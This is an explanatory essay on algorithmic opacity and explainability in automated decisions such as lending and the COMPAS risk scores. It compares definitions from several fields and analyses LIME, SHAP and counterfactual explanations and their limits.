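People who judge models by intuition need a default for rules they can't make sense of. Selbst and Barocas observe that computer scientists tend to remove rules that look wrong and keep those that are merely strange. Some lawyers would instead treat the strange rules as suspect. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine an employer whose model selects applicants by musical taste, which correlates with both job performance and membership of a legally protected group. If the employer can't say why musical taste should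 predict performance, Grimmelmann and Westreich would have courts presume that the model is really detecting group membership. Selbst and Barocas reply that an unknown third factor might explain both the taste and the performance.

Selbst and Barocas also describe how a ban on nonintuitive rules could backfire. In their example, a lender's model uses social-media data, predicts default reliably and refuses Black applicants more often than white ones. If the law demanded an intuitive link, the lender would lose in court if its engineers could say only that the data showed a connection. Yet the engineers might have tested the model with and without that data and found that including it narrowed the racial gap. Nobody could learn this from the model's rules, which is one reason Selbst and Barocas want developers to document their choices.

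### Would causes help?

Critics often blame such problems on machine learning's use of correlations, and suggest restricting models to causes. Selbst and Barocas think the critics really object to correlations that don't fit a familiar causal explanation, even though that explanation may be false. For instance, few people find the −20 in Ana's formula strange, although a missed payment and a later default may both result from a low or irregular income.

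Careful experiments can also reveal causal links as unexpected as anything in a lender's records, since a person's behaviour may depend on mood, sleep, food and much else. Suppose the bank gave spare batteries to a random half of its borrowers and that half repaid more often. The bank would have good evidence that battery power affects repayment, but Ana might be as puzzled as before, and nobody would have shown that refusing her was fair. Selbst and Barocas accept that causal rules might predict more reliably, but they doubt that this would satisfy people who ask for causes precisely because they don't think accurate prediction is enough to justify a decision.

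Their argument leaves out a practical advantage of causal knowledge, which is that it helps a lender judge whether a rule will survive manipulation. If applicants discover the battery rule, they will all charge their phones, and the correlation may disappear. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) gives a similar example, in which a model learns to judge borrowers by their clothes. Good clothes may well be correlated with income, but wearing them does not make anyone creditworthy, and Kroll thinks a proper review should reject such a model. Causal knowledge does not, however, show whether a rule is fair.

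### Kroll's objection

Kroll, a computer scientist, argues that no system is "wholly inscrutable". People build systems for a purpose, and somebody has to decide that a system is fit for that purpose before using it. Others can ask for the reasons behind this decision even if nobody can follow the system's calculations. Kroll therefore considers it a category error to call a system a pure black box, because critics who do so look for understanding in its mechanics and overlook the people who chose to use it.

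He proposes two ways of understanding a system, named after two ways of defining a collection in logic. An *intensional* definition gives a rule for what belongs to the collection, and an *extensional* definition lists its members. Intensional understanding of a system covers its goals, its design and the alternatives its makers rejected. At Ana's bank, an examiner could ask why the managers chose to predict repayment rather than profit and set the threshold at 60. Extensional understanding comes from inputs, outputs and outcomes. The examiner could check how many borrowers at each score repaid, or whether the bank wrongly refuses one group more often than another.

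Kroll attributes whatever inscrutability remains to power and choice. Companies decide what to record and whom to tell, and they could choose methods that are easier to check. He notes that aircraft makers can give strong guarantees of safety even though aircraft are extremely complex. He calls it "malpractice" for a company to apply machine learning to a pile of data without considering what the results mean.

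Much of this dispute is about what "inscrutable" means. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable if people cannot follow its rules. Kroll denies that any system is inscrutable in the much stronger sense that nobody can understand anything important about it. He grants that learned models are generally "difficult to understand at a mechanistic level", which is close to what Selbst and Barocas mean. His remedy, that organisations disclose their assumptions and choices, is also similar to theirs. He cites a draft of Selbst and Barocas's article as an example of the demand that systems explain themselves, although the article argues that such explanations are not enough.

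Some of the disagreement is real. Kroll attributes inscrutability to power dynamics, not technical complexity. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* points out that even people with full access to a network's learning mechanism don't understand it, so limited access cannot be the whole cause. Kroll could answer that using such a network was a choice, but that would establish who is responsible for the lack of understanding without removing it.

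The pneumonia model is a harder case for Kroll. Its makers knew its purpose, data and results, and the model passed the usual tests. They largely had both of his kinds of understanding, but they discovered the problem with asthma only when they read the rules of a simpler model trained on the same data. When people have wrongly judged a system fit for use, knowing their reasons is no substitute for reading its rules.

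### Rules that nobody can read in advance

The legal scholar Strandburg, in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), accepts Selbst and Barocas's definition and asks how inscrutability affects the people who make and apply rules. Suppose a US government agency, rather than a bank, lends to people like Ana. Congress sets the goal, the agency turns it into criteria, and officials apply the criteria to each applicant. These people have to explain themselves to one another as well as to Ana. Before adopting a rule, the agency must normally publish it with reasons, invite public comments and respond to the major criticisms, and a court may later examine the record.

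Even if the agency uses a neural network, it can explain most of its system. It can say which criteria it has automated, which features the network uses, what outcome the network predicts, and how officials should combine the score with other information. It can also describe the training data and test results. Members of the public can raise serious objections from this information alone. In Strandburg's example, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know the risk of a serious crime, but the available data may record arrests for any crime. Anyone can criticise that substitution without seeing the network's weights.

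The step from the features to the score is the part that is hard to explain, and Strandburg identifies several resulting losses. One is that nobody can read the rule in advance to look for blind spots. If the agency published Ana's formula, a carers' charity might notice that it penalises people who have just moved to look after a relative. With a network, the charity would know that the number of months at an address was an input, but not how this affected such people's scores. Statistical tests may not reveal the problem either, because they cover only the kinds of cases in the data.

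Officials also find it harder to make sensible exceptions. A judge considering departing from a recommended sentence needs to know what the recommendation already takes into account, whereas a court can apply a fixed blood-alcohol limit for drivers without knowing the reason for the number. An official who knows that Ana missed her payment while in hospital cannot tell how much of the network's low score is due to that missed payment.

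Finally, the agency's lending experts and its data scientists have to design the criteria together, although neither group knows the other's field well. Many agencies buy their tools from outside companies, whose confidentiality agreements can make it even harder for the two groups to talk.

Strandburg responds to the common objection that human decision-makers are black boxes too. She argues that the law requires officials to give reasons precisely because their thinking is hidden and they are prone to bias and error. The reasons need not be an accurate report of their thoughts. An agency with hundreds of employees has no single train of thought to report, but having to write down its reasons can still expose gaps and inconsistencies.

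Strandburg does not rule out agencies' use of inscrutable tools. If the law required a full account of how every possible case would come out, agencies and courts might decide that the duty to explain rarely applies. She would have agencies publish everything they can explain about a tool, and let lawmakers and the public decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for a given kind of decision.

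Strandburg's more recent work puts less weight on the technical difficulty. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, say that the importance of technical opacity is "often overstated", since organisations can disclose a good deal about even the most opaque model. They focus instead on deliberate secrecy, which brings Strandburg closer to Kroll. But the disclosures they have in mind, such as error rates and the characteristics of the training data, would not let the carers' charity read the rule.

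## Which of these properties can a system have without the others?

A bank can publish its whole model without Ana being able to follow its decision. It can also keep secret a formula that she could work through in a minute. Six versions of her case show which of the properties can occur alone.

### Six ways to refuse a loan

Ana's bank could use any of the following:

- *A secret points card.* The bank keeps its usual formula, which gives Ana 52 points, in a drawer.
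- *A published points card.* The bank prints the same formula on its website and tells Ana which facts it holds about her.
- *A published card with an unexplained variable.* The bank drops the months at her address and instead gives 20 points to anyone whose phone battery is at 40% or more. Ana's is at 31%, so she scores 60 − 20 = 40. Charging her phone would bring her to 60 and get her the loan, but nobody can say why it should.
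- *A neural network with public weights.* Anyone can download the network, which has many millions of weights.
- *A proprietary neural network.* The network is the same, but its supplier keeps the weights secret.
- *A human official.* The official reads Ana's application, refuses it and mentions the missed payment.

The answers in the table depend on the definitions used here. A system is secret if the organisation withholds its rule from Ana. It is opaque to anyone who doesn't know how it gets from the facts about her to a decision. It is nonintuitive, which is a separate property, to anyone who doesn't know why its rule predicts repayment. A system is interpretable if a person with access to it could simulate it, and inscrutable if it is too complex for that.

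| System | Secret? | Opaque to Ana? | Opaque to experts with full access? | Inscrutable? | Nonintuitive? | Interpretable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret points card | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Published points card | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Published card with battery rule | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network with public weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody can tell | No |
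| Proprietary neural network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody can tell | No |
| Human official | Not deliberately | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Not judging by the stated reason | No |

The official is the hardest case to classify. People can give reasons for their decisions but, as Lipton observes, have none of the three forms of transparency. "Inscrutable" describes rules, so the term may not apply to the official, because nobody knows whether the official follows any rules that could be written down. Whether people should accept this lack of transparency from an official but not from a machine is a separate dispute.

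If the variable on the battery card were labelled only "K", Ana could still add up her points, so the card would remain simulatable. But it would fail Lipton's test of decomposability, which rules out models with anonymous features, and Ana would not know which fact about herself to check or change.

### What follows from what

An inscrutable system is opaque even to experts if opacity means not knowing how the system reaches a decision. Knowing that requires understanding the system's rules, and inscrutable rules resist understanding even after full disclosure. The same conclusion doesn't follow from Durán and Formanek's definition, under which a system is opaque when people can't survey the justification for its results. An expert with good evidence that a network is reliable might be able to survey that justification without being able to follow the network at all.

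A system can be opaque without being inscrutable, as the secret card is to Ana, who could easily follow it if she saw it. In the table, the systems that are opaque to experts are also inscrutable, except perhaps the official, but this is because the table ignores training-opacity. If training-opacity counts, even Ana's formula is opaque to an expert who has not seen the bank's old records.

In the table, whatever is opaque to the experts is also opaque to Ana. This assumption is safe only for the rule itself, because the experts have more skill than Ana and at least as much access to the rule. Ana may know other facts that they don't, for example that the missed payment on her file belongs to another customer.

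Secrecy makes a system opaque only to people who can't otherwise find out how it works. A clerk at the bank who applied for a loan would already know what was on the card, and an outsider who could submit enough test applications might work it out.

Secrecy and interpretability are independent. The cards and networks include both secret and public examples of interpretable and uninterpretable models. This assumes that a model is interpretable if a person could understand it when given access to it. If interpretability means what Ana understands now, the secret card is not interpretable to her.

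A model cannot be both interpretable and inscrutable if simulation is the test for both. Looser definitions allow the combination. Rudin's spectrum of interpretability includes even lightly constrained models, such as those in which a higher income never lowers a score. A huge network could satisfy that constraint, and Ana would still be unable to work out her score. Under Erasmus and colleagues' definition, a network also becomes interpretable when somebody produces a simpler approximation of it.

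Writers can disagree in the same way about whether rules can be both inscrutable and nonintuitive. Rules can't be both if "nonintuitive" applies only to rules that people can follow, but Selbst and Barocas say that machine-learning models can be both. This could make sense if the two words describe different parts of a model. An analyst who changed one input at a time might discover that a network favours applicants with charged phones and be baffled by that, while the rest of the network remained impossible to follow.

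None of these properties requires machine learning. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of intersecting rules, all written by people, can be more than anyone can take in. A benefits agency's system could therefore be inscrutable without using machine learning.

### The same words in different fields

Selbst and Barocas complain that writers treat opacity as a synonym for secrecy, as the opposite of transparency and, by implication, as an obstacle to understanding. Burrell applies the word to every cause on her list. Selbst and Barocas adapt that list but use the word only for secrecy. They think the word best fits a system that people know exists but whose workings they cannot see. Lipton, who uses "transparency" to mean understanding a model, calls it the opposite of both opacity and "blackbox-ness".

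Applying each usage to two of Ana's cases shows how far they diverge.

| Source | Field | Term | Does it cover the secret card? | Does it cover the network with public weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burrell | Sociology | Opacity | Yes | Yes |
| Selbst and Barocas | Law and information science | Opacity | Yes | No, they would call it inscrutable |
| Lipton | Computer science | Opacity, black box | No | Yes |
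| Rudin | Computer science | Black box | Yes | Yes |
| Rystrøm and colleagues | Public administration | Black box | No | Yes |

A lawyer who follows Selbst and Barocas and a computer scientist who follows Lipton would give opposite answers in both cases, even if they agreed on every fact about the two systems. They would also recommend different remedies for "opacity", because publication would remove the lawyer's kind but not the computer scientist's.

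A single work can use a term in more than one sense. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) say that opacity is essentially a lack of interpretability, but add that it also arises when the input data are unknown. By that standard, Ana's formula would be opaque to someone who could read every line of it but had not seen her file. Wetzel and colleagues also rate types of model for interpretability from 1 to 5, with linear regression at 5 and neural networks at 1. The rating does not depend on a model's size, so a weighted sum of 5,000 features would still score 5.

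Loose usage can lead researchers to apply findings about one kind of system to another. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 highly cited papers on AI in government and found that 31% justified their research by referring to a different kind of system from the one they studied, and 41% drew broader conclusions than their system supported. They give the example of a paper that opens with the dangers of black-box risk scores and then examines a rule-based benefits calculator.

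### COMPAS

COMPAS, a program that scores defendants for US courts, most resembles the secret points card. Scoring defendants does not require secrecy. According to *Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Brenner et al., 2020), some US states use transparent arithmetic scoring, while others buy commercial tools such as COMPAS.

The company behind it, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. Its guide for practitioners contains a formula for the risk of violent reoffending, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reproduce. In slightly tidier form it reads:

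violent risk = −w × age − w × age at first arrest + w × history of violence + w × vocation and education + w × history of noncompliance

Each w is a weight, which may differ from term to term. The last three terms are *subscales*, numbers that summarise groups of answers to a questionnaire. The guide lists the answers that belong to each subscale but omits the weights and the method of combining the answers. The program converts the formula's result to a score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local population.

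As documented, this is Ana's formula with five terms instead of three. Rudin relies on this documentation to call COMPAS secret but not complicated, and adds that experts designed it without any standard machine-learning algorithm.

Secrecy has made it hard to establish even how many inputs COMPAS uses. Researchers often wrote that it used 137, the number of items on its questionnaire. Equivant called this a serious error in its *Official Response to Science Advances* and put the number at six, saying that most of the items assess a person's needs rather than risk. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) accept in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137 items. The company may be counting each subscale as one input, although that would give five for the published formula. The number of relevant answers also affects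 how many people are exposed to clerical errors. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 23% of people would be affected by at least one error with 26 relevant answers, compared with 73% with 130.

#### The ProPublica analysis

In 2016, journalists at the American investigative news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS from outside. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) recounts that they collected the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014 and tracked their later arrests until March 2016. The journalists reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low-risk more often. They also fitted a statistical model to the scores and found that being Black was associated with a higher score among people of similar age and criminal history. According to Hamilton,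 prominent news sites presented the story as further proof of racism in criminal justice.

In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant rejected the conclusion that COMPAS was racially biased. Criminologists made a similar case in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, attributing that conclusion to faulty statistics. Part of the dispute was about how to define fairness, but Rudin and colleagues instead objected that ProPublica had guessed wrongly how COMPAS uses age.

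ProPublica's statistical model put defendants into three broad age groups and treated everyone in a group alike. If scores actually fall steeply with each year of age among young adults, and the Black defendants in a group are younger on average, the model would attribute some of the effect of age to race.

To estimate that effect, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest raw scores at each age. These probably belonged to people with no criminal history or other risk factors, which would leave age as the only influence on their scores. The lowest scores followed a bent line, not the straight one that the guide's formula predicts. Each extra year lowered the violence score by about 0.205 up to age 22, but by only 0.026 after 48. For the general score, the researchers subtracted the estimated effect of age and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history. Adding race reduced the typical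 error of their best method only from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

This conclusion is also a guess about a hidden formula. The researchers had none of the 12 answers about work and education or the 10 about drug use, and they acknowledge they cannot verify their hypotheses. Their objection also does not remove the difference in error rates, since they found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

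The company replied that the formula in the guide was an informal description, and that agencies using COMPAS already had full access to its variables and scoring. Rudin and colleagues note that the people being scored do not have this access. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the scores, but the reports judges receive must state that the company has withheld the weights as proprietary. COMPAS is therefore opaque to defendants and often to judges, though perhaps not to the agencies that run it.

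The company's reply also weakens the evidence that COMPAS is interpretable, because Rudin relied on the company's documentation. A bent line is still easy to read, so COMPAS probably is interpretable, but outsiders can't confirm this without the subscales. They also can't explain individual scores that look wrong. One man in the Florida data had 22 arrests and 40 charges but received the lowest possible score for violence, and the researchers could not tell whether this was a clerical error or the formula's normal result.

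COMPAS also shows that a rule can make intuitive sense and still be objectionable. Its questionnaire asks people how hard it is for them to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage. Most readers can see why the answer might predict crime, but may not think courts should hold it against a defendant.

#### Shorter rules

Researchers soon found much simpler models that did about as well. One came from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. Rudin gives the whole model:

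- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. In January 2018, a study in *Science Advances* reported that two features, age and criminal record, were also enough to match COMPAS. According to The Verge's *Mechanical Turkers may have out-predicted the most popular crime-predicting algorithm*, COMPAS did no better in the study than the average person's guess.

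equivant objected that the researchers had probably built and tested the two-feature model on the same data, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. This is a fair general concern, but a model with two features has little room to fit accidents in the data. The company also welcomed the finding of "virtually equal predictive accuracy" as confirmation that COMPAS works. Equal accuracy does count in favour of COMPAS as a predictor, but it also means that the secrecy bought no extra accuracy in these tests. The result may not hold elsewhere. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It’s COMPASlicated*, warn against using the ProPublica data as a benchmark without attention to its context.

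Rudin and colleagues value the CORELS list because people can see what it does and criticise it, though they do not recommend that courts adopt it. Anyone who reads the first line will notice that it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no previous offences.

These comparisons are now several years old, but COMPAS is still in use. CUNY's *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars*, a teaching case, lists a defence of the tool that equivant published in 2024. The University of New Mexico's *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) analyses four years of results from a county jail. The core version now has 43 scales. The tool includes a scale for predicting misconduct in custody, which researchers have tested much less often than the tool's predictions of crime after release.

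## Do explanations of single decisions make a model less opaque?

If Ana's bank used a neural network that nobody could follow, the bank might still be able to tell her something about why it refused her. Computer scientists have developed many post-hoc methods for explaining such decisions. With some of them, an analyst only needs to enter applications and read the scores, so they work even if the supplier keeps the network's weights secret. Three of the best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. They are easiest to understand when applied to Ana's original formula, because anyone can check the results.

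### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, or "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The method imitates a complicated model with a simple one, called a *local surrogate*, which only has to be accurate for cases similar to the one in question. For Ana's refusal, it would work like this:

1. *Sampling.* The program invents a large number of applicants by varying Ana's details at random, and runs each of them through the bank's model to get a score.
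2. *Weighting.* The program gives more weight to applicants who resemble Ana. Ribeiro and colleagues use the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is an applicant's distance from Ana and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. An applicant at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away gets 0.02.
3. *Fitting.* The program looks for a short weighted sum that reproduces the model's scores as closely as possible. It does this by minimising the total of weight × (model's score − surrogate's score)² over all the invented applicants, with a limit on the number of features.

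The surrogate's weights are the explanation. For Ana's formula they would be 2, 0.5 and −20, because the formula is already a weighted sum.

Suppose the bank now deducts another 12 points from anyone who earns less than 32,000 and has missed a payment. Ana's score falls to 40. If only her income rose, her score would rise by 2 points per thousand, with a jump of 12 points at 32,000. A surrogate fitted to a small neighbourhood that stops short of the jump would give income a weight of about 2. A larger neighbourhood that includes the jump would produce a higher weight, because the score rises from 40 at 30,000 to 60 at 34,000, an average of 5 points per thousand. Both weights describe the model correctly, but Ana could not interpret either without knowing the size of the neighbourhood.

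Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that represents it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits and reporting the result. They also show that LIME can expose a bad model, using a program that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94% of test messages correctly, but LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The test data had the same pattern, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

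### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, compares a score with a reference and divides the difference among the features. Suppose the average applicant to Ana's bank earns 35,000, has lived at the same address for 20 months and has missed half a payment. This applicant scores 70 + 10 − 10 = 70, which is 18 more than Ana. For a weighted sum, if the features are independent of one another, each contribution is the weight multiplied by the difference between Ana's value and the average:

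- Income: 2 × (30 − 35) = −10
- Months at address: 0.5 × (24 − 20) = +2
- Missed payments: −20 × (1 − 0.5) = −10

These add up to −18. Income and the missed payment tie, so SHAP would not help a bank that had to name one main reason. The result also depends on the reference. If the bank compared Ana with its average accepted borrower, who might earn 32,000 and have no missed payments, income would contribute −4 and the missed payment −20.

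Without the missed payment, Ana would gain 20 points, because she would then have a better record than the average applicant. She could easily misread the original figures, which give the missed payment a contribution of −10, as meaning that she would gain only 10.

When features interact, their contributions depend on the order in which the calculation introduces them. With the version of the formula that has the extra deduction of 12 points, the calculation starts with the average applicant and switches to Ana's details one at a time. The deduction appears only once both her income and her missed payment have been introduced, so the calculation attributes it to whichever of the two comes second. Three features can be introduced in six orders.

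| Order | Income | Months at address | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income before missed payments (3 orders) | −10 | +2 | −22 | −30 |
| Missed payments before income (3 orders) | −22 | +2 | −10 | −30 |
| Average of all 6 | −16 | +2 | −16 | −30 |

SHAP reports the averages, which take the score from 70 to 40. The general formula for the contribution of a feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

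Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. The term v(S) is the score when the features in S have Ana's values and the rest have reference values. The fraction in the first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. SHAP programs usually average the model's output over a sample of real people instead of using one average person. The two methods give the same result for a weighted sum, but their results can differ when features interact.

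Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in game theory to divide the proceeds of cooperation among players. Lundberg and Lee prove that only this division satisfies three conditions: the contributions add up to the score, a missing feature contributes nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. The proof does not determine what "missing" should mean. The computation needed for exact values also grows quickly with the number of features, and 20 features already form more than a million sets. A common version called KernelSHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of the sets.

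### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the decision. Under the original formula, Ana would have scored 60 points with an income of 34,000, or 72 with a clean payment record, and either change would have got her the loan.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) developed the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and think none of this requires an account of the model's internal logic. To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an altered applicant x′ that minimises:

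λ × (model's score for x′ − target score)² + distance between x and x′

The program raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread among all applicants, then adding up the results. If incomes typically vary by 8,000 and missed payments by 1, a raise of 4,000 counts as 0.5 and removing the missed payment counts as 1, so the bank would tell Ana about her income. If incomes varied by only 3,000, the raise would count as 1.33, and the bank would tell her about the missed payment instead.

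The choice of distance measure had a large effect in one of their experiments. They trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance test score and race. The researchers then looked for the changes that would have earned an average prediction for a Black student with a grade average of 2.4 and a test score of 28.5. A simple distance measure gave a grade average of 4.8, which is above the top of the usual American four-point scale. After they adjusted the measure for spread, it gave a test score of 35.8 and left the grade average unchanged.

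Both answers also changed the student's race to white, which showed that the network's prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that race may still have mattered when a counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

### What remains opaque

The three methods answer different questions, and each leaves Ana ignorant of something else.

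| Method | Question | What Ana still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | How does the model respond to small changes in her details? | How it treats people unlike her, or larger changes |
| SHAP | How much did each fact contribute to the gap between her score and the reference? | What would happen if one of those facts changed |
| Counterfactual | What change would have got her the loan? | What other changes would have worked, and why the change matters |

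None of them reduces training-opacity, because they do not show how the bank's records led to the model. They also do little to reduce Søgaard's inference-opacity, since experts still could not say why, in general, the network gives its answers. A nonintuitive rule, such as the one about phone batteries, remains just as hard to make sense of.

A good explanation can still make the scoring less opaque to Ana. If the missed payment on her file belongs to another customer, she could discover the mistake from any of the three. The scoring would remain opaque to her under Humphreys's strict definition, but it would be less opaque than before under Kempt's, which allows for degrees.

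### How often explanations disagree

Ana can trust an explanation only if it has high fidelity to the model, which is hard to check. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true importance of each feature in most real systems, so they examined whether different explanation methods at least agree with each other.

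They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where, according to one explanation, the applicant's bankruptcy had made refusal more likely, and according to another, less likely.

The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, to models trained on four sets of data. One of their measures is:

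feature agreement = features in both top-k lists ÷ k

If Ana's top two features were income and missed payments under one method, and income and months at address under another, the methods would share one of two features, an agreement of 0.5. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank or the same sign under both methods.

For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which had 20 features, and was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top words in the same positions. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well about which patches of an image mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical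 rankings).

Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Methods can disagree in this way without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that methods often differ because they calculate different quantities. For Ana's original formula, LIME gives a missed payment ten times the weight of a thousand in income, while SHAP assigns the two features equal contributions, and both are correct. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report the assumptions behind every explanation, including the reference and the neighbourhood. This would help a data scientist more than it would help Ana, who would have to know what the assumptions meant.

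Explanations can also vary when the method stays the same. LIME samples at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation? (2019)* identifies this as one source of uncertainty in LIME's results. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured such variation in a narrower experiment than that of Krishna and colleagues. Patel trained one model to predict whether people in an old US census earned more than $50,000. Without changing the model, Patel then replaced people's exact ages with the midpoints of three, five or ten age bands, using two ways of drawing the bands, and explained the predictions for the same 120 people each time.

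Patel also reran each method on unaltered data to separate the effect of the bands from chance. SHAP's figure for age changed by more than its random variation in all six versions, while LIME's did so in only two. However, LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much from run to run, so this difference doesn't make it more dependable. Depending on the version, between 45% and 94% of people got a clearly different SHAP figure for age even though the predicted class stayed the same. LIME's figures also changed while the fit of its surrogate hardly did, so a good fit did not guarantee a stable explanation.

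However, the order of the features hardly changed, and the top three usually stayed the same. Patel's results are fairly reassuring if a bank gives applicants only a list of main reasons, but less so if it also prints the numbers. The experiment covers only one model and one altered feature. Rounding someone's age also changes the model's input, so some of the change in SHAP's figures reflects that real difference.

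People who supply explanations can also select or engineer them to mislead.

### What explanations cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of these limits would remain even if every explanation were calculated perfectly. The paper considers methods that, like SHAP, are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the reference group. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's effect.

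An example shows how such a method can fail. Suppose two banks score applicants on income alone. Both give 60 points to Ana, who earns 30,000, and 70 to the average applicant, who earns 35,000. With the average applicant as the reference, SHAP assigns Ana's income −10 at both banks. At the first bank, each extra thousand adds 2 points. At the second, the score drops to 58 at 31,000 and then climbs to 70 at 35,000. A raise of 1,000 would help Ana at the first bank and hurt her at the second, and she could not tell from the −10 which would happen.

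Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general for models flexible enough to behave this way, including ordinary neural networks. With only the SHAP values, one cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing at whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the feature affects the output at all. The theorem concerns the worst case, and a real lending model may be less erratic, but the researchers also found failures on average in tests with eight standard data sets. They recommend deciding exactly what question to answer and then running the model many times to answer it, as the clerk could do for Ana.

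The theorem doesn't apply to very restricted models such as Ana's formula, but *Sum-of-Parts (2023)* proves a separate impossibility result for extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated features. The paper proposes giving credit to groups of features instead of single ones.

Many different models could have produced the bank's decision to refuse Ana. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out enough of these models to narrow down how the bank might treat other cases. They prove that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, however large, and that counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function. Both become informative once people know that the model is simple enough.

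Suppose the bank tells Ana that she would have scored 60 with an income of 34,000. If she knows nothing else about its model, she can't conclude that 35,000 would also be enough. If she knows that the score never changes by more than 3 points for each 1,000 of income, she can conclude that she would score at least 57 at 35,000. This doesn't guarantee her a loan, but it rules out many possibilities. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that organisations supply such facts about a model along with the explanation.

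### The "bait and switch"

Rudin objected that post-hoc explanations must be wrong in some cases. Babic and Cohen (2023) develop this objection into a legal and moral argument in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*. They argue that policymakers who demand explanations want the actual reasons for a decision, but methods such as LIME and SHAP supply rationalisations after the fact.

They imagine a law school that admits students by their college grade average and their score on the LSAT, an entrance test. The school could use a weighted sum, which makes 9 mistakes on 150 invented students, or a small neural network, which makes 6. The network's boundary between admission and rejection is a curve. To explain a rejection, the school approximates the curve with a straight line.

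Babic and Cohen first object that the line is a poor guide to action. It fits the curve well for students with an LSAT score of about 165, but not for those with 175. A student with 175 who relied on it would think a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, when the network requires at least 3.4.

A defender of LIME could reply that it would draw a different line for that student. Babic and Cohen think this makes matters worse, because two rejected students could compare their explanations and find that each was given a rule that would have admitted the other. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design" and compare them to the explanation of a court clerk who doesn't know why a judge refused someone parole. The clerk notices that everyone granted parole that morning had earned a high-school certificate in prison, and tells the prisoner he was refused because he lacked one.

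Babic and Cohen also answer the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who argues that a bank only needs to give a legitimate reason consistent with the facts, even if that reason did not lead to the refusal. They reply that people need the actual reason in order to plan. If a pilot slows down because of cloud but tells the pilot behind that the gap between them had grown too wide, the two may collide the next time they meet cloud. The law has to be lenient with judges because they may not know their own motives, but an organisation that uses an interpretable model does not have that excuse.

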